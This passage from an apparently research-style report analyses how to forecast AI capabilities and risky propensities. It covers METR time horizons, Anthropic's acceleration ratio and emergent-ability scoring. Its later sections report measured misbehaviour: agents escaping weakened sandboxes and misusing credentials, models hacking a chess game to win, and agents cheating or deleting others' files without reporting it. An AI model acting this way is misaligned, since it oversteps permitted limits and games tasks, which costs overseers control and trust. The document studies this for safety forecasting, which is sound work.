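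- Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Adjusting for errors in the task lengths lowered it by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR regarded this figure as very uncertain.

Most of these results stayed inside METR's wide confidence intervals. However, the choices affected the newest and strongest model most, and the last point on a line influences its slope more than a point in the middle does.

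The horizontal scale of each model's curve may be uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from the uneven scale. This can't explain the growth since then, from an hour to many hours.

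### Four curves for the same data

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested whether a straight line was the right shape for the change in ability over time. On the log scale METR uses, a straight line means exponential growth. The reanalysis used a statistical model that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling all fitted the models in METR's updated set about equally well.

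On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached it. For a 125-year horizon, the average dates for the straight line and the quadratic were more than two and a half years apart.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that adding models going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes, leaving the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. The analyst then added the older models and found much the same result, with a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. METR notes on its page that if growth has not started to slow, small differences in the data can put an S-curve's ceiling almost anywhere.

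The kink in the trend line could come from a change of training method. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, one of the seven shapes it compared had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A forecaster who accepts that description has to predict when developers will next change their methods, which can't be read from a curve fitted to past releases.

### METR's defence of the slope

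Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors answered critics on behalf of METR. The author agreed that horizon estimates for individual models were imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 then ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But the author stood by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six or seven months, and its projection of a one-month horizon in about 2030.

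The mathematics supports part of this defence. If every horizon is wrong by the same percentage, the whole line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. Even a large error in one model matters little when horizons cover a wide range. If GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 0.5 seconds instead of 3, the doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would be 5.3 months instead of 6.4, and including the models in between would reduce the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

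Propensities lack this protection because they cover a much narrower range. In the earlier example of a behaviour that rose from 2% to 5% to 9%, the slope was 0.79 log-odds per generation. If the first rate was really 4%, twice the measured value, the slope falls by nearly half, to 0.43.

A slope that is little affected by measurement error can still be a bad forecast, because the true rate of progress may change. The METR author said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, doubling about every three and a half months. A colleague had pointed out, however, that if METR was misjudging the length of its longest tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress had sped up in 2025.

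### The seven-month line in late 2026

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

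A seven-month doubling time implied just under three doublings in the 20 months after the paper, which would have taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon to about 6 hours. Horizons instead doubled about five and a half times and reached a working week, or about 40 hours, so the original line was too low by a factor of six or seven. Of the three rates METR published in January 2026, the one fitted to models since 2023 came closest, predicting 37 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original range.

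Progress on the benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which would mean the trends differ in slope as well as level. The same problem would affect a forecast of sabotage or deception if evaluators measured the trend in artificial scenarios and applied it to real use.

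### Anthropic's slope ratio

METR's line describes the whole industry over several years. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its own models' rate of improvement had recently changed. It described the test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on what it found when testing the model.

Anthropic built its own index, the AECI, from the method behind the ECI and added internal benchmarks. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic took the best configuration of each of its models and dropped any model that did not beat the previous best. It then picked a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean capability was growing twice as fast after the breakpoint as before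 it.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and found that the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. Moving the break one model later, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, hardly changed the earlier slope (15.5 versus 15.7 points a year) but more than doubled the later one, from 28.8 to 67.4.

With the later breakpoint, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. Let b be the old slope, e the new model's height above the old line, and Δ the time since the breakpoint. If the two lines meet at the breakpoint, then

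slope ratio = (b + e/Δ)/b = 1 + e/(bΔ).

Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, fits a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Δ is 0.167 years and the ratio is about 3.6. (It differs from 4.3 because the two cards used slightly different fits.) Each extra point on Mythos Preview's score adds 0.44 to the ratio. If Mythos Preview had been announced six months after Opus 4.6 instead of two, with the same 5.8-point lead, the ratio would have been 1.9.

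Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within the trend's normal error. If Opus 4.7 had been the next frontier model instead of Mythos Preview, the formula would still have given a ratio of about 1.4. Over such a short interval, a deviation within normal error can look like a 40% acceleration.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. This rule makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but it excludes a release that does unusually badly and keeps one that does unusually well as the latest point on the steeper line. Evaluators measuring a propensity have no reason to use this rule, because a model that deceives people less often than its predecessor is as informative as one that deceives them more often.

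Mythos Preview was probably a real departure from the old trend. With eight equally spaced models, the 95% prediction interval for the next one extends about 3.1 times the typical scatter on either side of the line. Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above the line, falls outside that interval if the scatter is less than about 1.9 points. Anthropic described the historical trend as steady, which suggests the scatter was small. The company also refitted its index as of each earlier release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

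The size of the departure was much less certain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview to be scored precisely. Anthropic computed its error bars by refitting the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much one model might differ from another by chance. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

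### What later models did to the ratio

One unusually good model could reflect a one-time jump or a steeper trend. After a one-time jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If the trend has become steeper, they should keep pulling further ahead of the old line. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points puts models about five months ahead permanently, whereas a doubled slope puts them one year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two.

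Anthropic's later estimates suggest that the slope changed, but by less than the highest ratio implied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a ratio of about 1.7 from a later system card, for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 when the data include models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, a reader could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore be unable to tell a change in slope from a single step, even when the company can.

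According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed internal data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

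The choice of benchmarks may also affect how much acceleration an index shows. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics. If so, the two indices could show different accelerations for the same models without either being wrong.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress at about twice the earlier pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report. The interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 2. METR's *Review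 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gains. In April Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains in Mythos Preview and concluded that the advances came from human research. By November METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration then under way, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The public can't check either judgement properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically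 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives a simpler check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A line with that slope through GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, reaches about 168 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and it scored 174, five points above the previous record. The line was too low by about six points, or more than five months of progress at that rate. Drawing the line through one model is rough, but Epoch AI also found that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within about a week, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

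Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is one of the few forecasters to have published a full range for a capability trend before the results came in. In January 2026, the long-run trend in time horizons implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November, the best models had reached about a working week, the top of the forecast range, with more than a month of the year left.

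*METR Time Horizons*, another forecast from early 2026, took the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by METR's November update, which gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

The seven-month line, the ECI line and Cotra's central forecast were all too low. These errors reflect the same acceleration and many of the same models, so they are not independent and are weak evidence that the next capability forecast will also be too low.

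## Sudden jumps in past benchmark scores

METR's and Epoch AI's capability measures rose faster than forecasters expected, but they had been rising all along. On individual benchmarks, scores have sometimes stayed at chance for several models and then jumped with the next. This pattern is especially dangerous for a safety forecast because flat results look reassuring.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

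Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better.

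Experts sometimes found a plausible but wrong explanation for flat scores. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which was the same general kind of model as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much compute, then scored well above chance.

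Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors, by how scores changed as models grew. The totals below come from counting the tasks in their lists.

| Pattern as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance, then jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM, then jumped | 42 |
| Near chance in every model | 45 |
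| Other, including 5 that got worse | 40 |

Before PaLM, results on 87 tasks were flat. With PaLM, scores jumped on 42 of them, or 48%. This is a rough base rate, since all 42 jumps came from a single model family and two of the researchers judged by eye what counted as near chance. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped, so a forecaster could not easily have guessed which tasks would.

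On 14 of the 42 tasks, a mid-sized PaLM model made the jump and the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though the PaLM model had fewer parameters and used less compute. Something in Google's training recipe other than scale must have contributed.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

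P(success) = p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 98% | 67% |

The model improves from each row to the next, but a test that counts only finished tasks would give the first three rows scores near zero. Even with an 80% chance of success at each step, a model would probably fail all 50 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same effect from how language models improve with size. A model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its average error in predicting the next token tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters, N, increases. If that error is (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative, the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability raised to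 the power L, so longer answers produce later and sharper jumps.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. A model might give the right answer a probability of 24% and a wrong one 28%, and score zero. If its successor gives them 29% and 27%, it scores full marks, although the probabilities have changed by no more than five percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by rescoring the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of checking whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had labelled by hand. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a score with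 a sharp cut-off.

Using log-odds solves part of the problem. In the 20-step example, going from 1.2% to 12% is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, and going from 12% to 67% is a rise of 2.7. A straight line through the log-odds of the first two rates would predict 62% for the third model. Log-odds don't help if the early results are all zero.

### Thresholds that survive finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. On six tasks, they also measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This probability was rising in small models while accuracy was still flat, but the researchers could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out emergent abilities.

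*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents stronger evidence for real thresholds. It scores checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three scores started to improve only after the model's pretraining error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, using continuous measurements of what happens inside them.

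Other jumps may appear only because of large gaps in compute between the models tested. Each of PaLM's three sizes used roughly eight times as much compute as the one below, so a score could have climbed steadily between two of them without anyone seeing it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled such gaps with results from about 100 public models from many developers. It reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few measures of capability, the first of which explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. It then fitted an S-curve relating those measures to the score on a harder task.

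With that many points, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues could predict them using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The method works because some of the weaker models are already on the lower part of the curve, where scores have begun to rise. A developer with three releases may have no model on that part of the curve.

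The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass/fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The pass/fail score may be the one that matters for safety, because harm begins when the whole task starts to succeed. If stealing data takes 20 steps, a model that completes only 19 of them steals nothing.

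A forecaster can use the finer score to predict the coarser one, but small errors in the first become larger errors in the second. If a model's accuracy per step is 95%, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If the forecast of that accuracy is off by two percentage points, the predicted success rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that makes one mistake may correct it, or may go on to make several more.

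### When repeated runs split into two groups

A jump can also come from chance differences in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 copies of a small addition model at each size, and the copies split into those that could handle longer sums and those that couldn't. As the models grew, the share that could rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A single run at each size will usually score close to the most common result.

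Finer scoring does not remove this kind of jump. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error. The researchers did find a real threshold size below which no copy succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most copies did. With only one run at each size, they would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

The researchers found the same split in a more realistic model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reset the final layer of each to different random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. Someone who trained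 only one copy on each mixture could therefore have seen what looked like a sudden new ability after a small change in the training data.

The study's grammar experiment comes closer to measuring a propensity. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. The correct English rule depends on sentence structure, and the other is a shortcut based on word order. The researchers then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Three-layer models scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the shortcut.

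If dangerous propensities behave like this, a larger model could be more consistent than its predecessor without being more likely to have learned the intended rule. Some copies learned the shortcut even when every informative sentence in the training data supported the correct rule. A developer could therefore release several well-behaved models and then, by chance, one that consistently behaves badly.

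### Trends that pointed the wrong way

Some short trends are misleading about the direction of change as well as its speed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that began in 2022, looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, a Google paper, then tested even larger models and found that performance on some of the tasks recovered. A forecaster who had only the results from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

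The effect of a training method can also reverse as models get larger. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved a model with 68 billion. A later study found the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the size at which the effect reversed was not fixed either. A developer who had tried the method only on small models might have abandoned what became a standard part of post-training.

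Scores on five BIG-Bench tasks got worse as models grew, and four of those tasks measure social bias, which is closer to a propensity than arithmetic is. One version of the bias benchmark BBQ is among the five, but scores on another version improved smoothly. For a behaviour like bias, the direction of the trend may depend on the test's format or scoring.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives one explanation for such reversals. In its counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer copies succeeded, even though the average among successful copies kept rising.

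The same thing can happen with single runs. Suppose the probability of learning some behaviour is 20%, 50% and 80% in three successive generations, and each model either learns it fully or not at all. The developer will see one clean jump upwards 64% of the time. In 16% of cases all three models give the same result, so the series is flat. In the other 20%, the behaviour disappears from one generation to the next, although the probability of learning it rose every time.

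### Two benchmarks that fell in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026). Those two scores don't show a sudden jump, because a score can rise quickly through the middle of its range even when progress is smooth. If the log-odds had risen at a constant rate over the 14 months, the score would have reached 50% in about six months and gone from 10% to 90% in about nine.

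Scores jumped more sharply on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

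The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions make the result a poor estimate of the risk to a real company, but they affect the comparison between generations less, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages. The 11 successes leave out runs that did not finish, but they alone imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence.

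*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two generations on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The challenges vary in difficulty, so a better model can solve some and not others, whereas Zero Energy is a single network that a model either gets through or doesn't.

Finer scoring made this step look less abrupt, but it would not have enabled forecasters to predict it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. A forecaster extrapolating from that difference would have expected another small gain, but the odds of solving a challenge rose by a factor of 3.5. Irregular's earlier assessment also recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. Comparing that figure with GPT-6 Astra's 38% would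 have overstated the change, because the 38% came from a different set of challenges.

### Which remedies carry over to propensities

Partial credit is often the cheapest way to get early warning of a capability. Before Zero Energy, the institute had built The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If every step is equally difficult and an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed is

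p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

An average of 22 steps implies a per-step accuracy of about 97.6% and a completion rate of 46%, which is compatible with 3 successes in 10. By the same formula, a model with 80% accuracy per step would complete about 4 steps on average and almost never finish, and one with 90% would complete about 9 and finish 3% of the time. Evaluators who recorded steps would see the average rise from 4 to 9 to 22. If they counted only completed attacks, they would probably see no successes from the first two models.

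Finer measurements also help when scores have reached their maximum. Both Astra models succeeded in all their completed runs on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours.

For propensities, evaluators can similarly record whether a model notices an opportunity to misbehave, considers taking it, tries, and succeeds, which helps separate skill from inclination. But misbehaviour may depend on one decision instead of 20 small steps. A model that slightly prefers to obey a restriction may obey it nearly every time, so a small change in that preference could make its successor break the restriction nearly every time. When a model expresses the decision in a few words, evaluators could measure the probability it gives to each option, as researchers do with multiple-choice tests. Identifying where the model made its decision is much harder in a long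 agent run.

Fine-tuning weaker models can give a different kind of warning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* explains that Snell and colleagues (2024) found an ability can appear in smaller models after training specifically on the task. The smaller models may have had the capacity but seen too few examples. A developer could therefore fine-tune its current model on a dangerous skill to get an idea of what the next generation might do without special training.

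This carries over poorly to propensities. Fine-tuning a model to deceive people changes the inclination the developer wants to measure. Success shows that the model can learn to deceive, but most capable models probably can. The number of examples it takes may be more informative, because a behaviour the model picks up from very few examples could also emerge by accident in ordinary training. Even then, a forecast would depend on how the developer trains the next model.

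Repeating training with different seeds is as useful for propensities as for capabilities, and it is the only one of these remedies that could reveal two groups like those in the grammar experiment. Repeating all of a large model's training costs too much, but a developer could repeat only the post-training from the same base model each time. This would miss any split that began in pretraining.

The choice of score can also make a propensity appear to jump. Safety teams often care whether a model will cause at least one serious incident. If it causes one with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 1,000 runs, a propensity of 0.01% gives a 10% chance of an incident, 0.1% gives 63%, and 1% makes an incident almost certain. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate the rate per run, then use it and the expected number of deployment runs to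 calculate the chance of an incident.

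## Dangerous behaviour measured across successive releases

Developers often run AI agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that restricts the files, tools and networks they can use. Anthropic tests how its models treat these restrictions by deliberately weakening the sandbox and leaving something useful outside it, such as a file or login credential. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Later models did so far less often, with rates of 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*).

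Weaker skills probably don't explain the fall, because Mythos 5.2 also got better at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

### What a forecaster would have predicted

Suppose a forecaster had treated Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as three successive generations and, after each result, had extended a straight line through the log-odds to predict the next. A single result can't determine a slope, so the first forecast would be no change.

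| Rates known so far | Forecast for the next model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 39% | 3.3% |
| 39%, 3.3% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 39%, 3.3%, 3.1% | 0.4% | not yet known |

The forecast would have been 12 times too high for Opus 5.5, then 17 times too low for Mythos 5.2. The latest forecast is no better founded, since its 95% interval covers almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The three rates look more like a single drop followed by a plateau, because the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is only about four scenarios in 1,800. A plateau would imply a rate of about 3% for the next model instead of 0.4%. It is also debatable whether the models form a single sequence, because Opus and Mythos are separate product lines.

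*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the rate fell, but that its researchers think supervised training data and RL environments that taught the models to respect boundaries may have contributed. If they are right, the next model's rate depends on whether its training includes similar lessons and whether those lessons cover the situations it will meet, neither of which can be inferred from the trend in past rates.

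### Reaching outside and misusing what is there

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published by Anthropic in November 2026, describes a more detailed test of the same problem. Siren gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. It has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, which are fixed so that every model faces the same test. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline, but none gives the model permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that come with its products.

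Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and *misaligned use*, which is use that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5.

A straight line through the percentages for Mythos 5 and 5.1 predicts an impossible −0.4% for the next model. A straight line through their log-odds predicts 5.7%, at least three and a half times the actual rate. With an assumed between-generation noise of 0.5 log-odds, the 95% interval around that second forecast would have run from 0.5% to 40%. This interval includes the actual rate, but also rates well above that of Mythos 5.

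The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A forecast of "sandbox escapes" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the three behaviours it covers.

Changing the instructions had as large an effect as changing the model. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundaries made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

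Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and automatically checked each command before it ran. With the rules and both measures in place, Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, and the other five models' rates fell to zero. An old model with good instructions and checks did better than the newest models without them, so anyone forecasting how often agents will misbehave in real use has to predict how companies will deploy them as well as how developers will train them.

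Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment and uses it to decide what to fix, so future scores will partly reflect how hard the company worked on this particular test.

### Cheating

Some misbehaviour has become more common between releases. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs. If the log-odds rose by the same amount again, the rate for the model after o3 would be 99%. The o1-preview figure counts attempts, so if the o3 figure counts only successful hacks, attempts rose by even more than these figures show.

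OpenAI's recent models nevertheless have the lowest rates on a broader test of cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and doesn't report it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, so each model has at least 125 runs.

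| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google seems to have made the most progress, from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon. However, this comparison probably mixes a change of size with a change of generation, because Google has traditionally used the name Flash for smaller, cheaper models. Google may also have changed its training data and methods between the two.

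Gemini 4 also includes several models, with cheating rates ranging from 8.0% to 19.5%. Gray Swan's reports on the Neon, Hydrogen and Carbon versions are dated within eight days of each other. If Neon is the successor to 3.8 Flash, the odds of cheating fell by a factor of 19, and a straight line predicts a rate of about 0.4% for the next generation. If the successor is the Gemini 4 model with the highest rate, the odds fell by a factor of 7 and the prediction is 3.4%. A fairer comparison would use a Flash model from each generation, or a larger model from each.

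Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are a better match because they belong to the same product line. The rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%, which implies 1.1% for the next model if the odds fall by the same factor again. Gray Swan's 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the odds could have fallen by a factor of 2 to 14, even if the figure for Opus 5 is exact. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later and shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, also scored 4.1%. As in the sandbox test, a large fall was followed by little or no change. A single change in Anthropic's training could have produced both falls, so the two tests are not independent evidence of a pattern.

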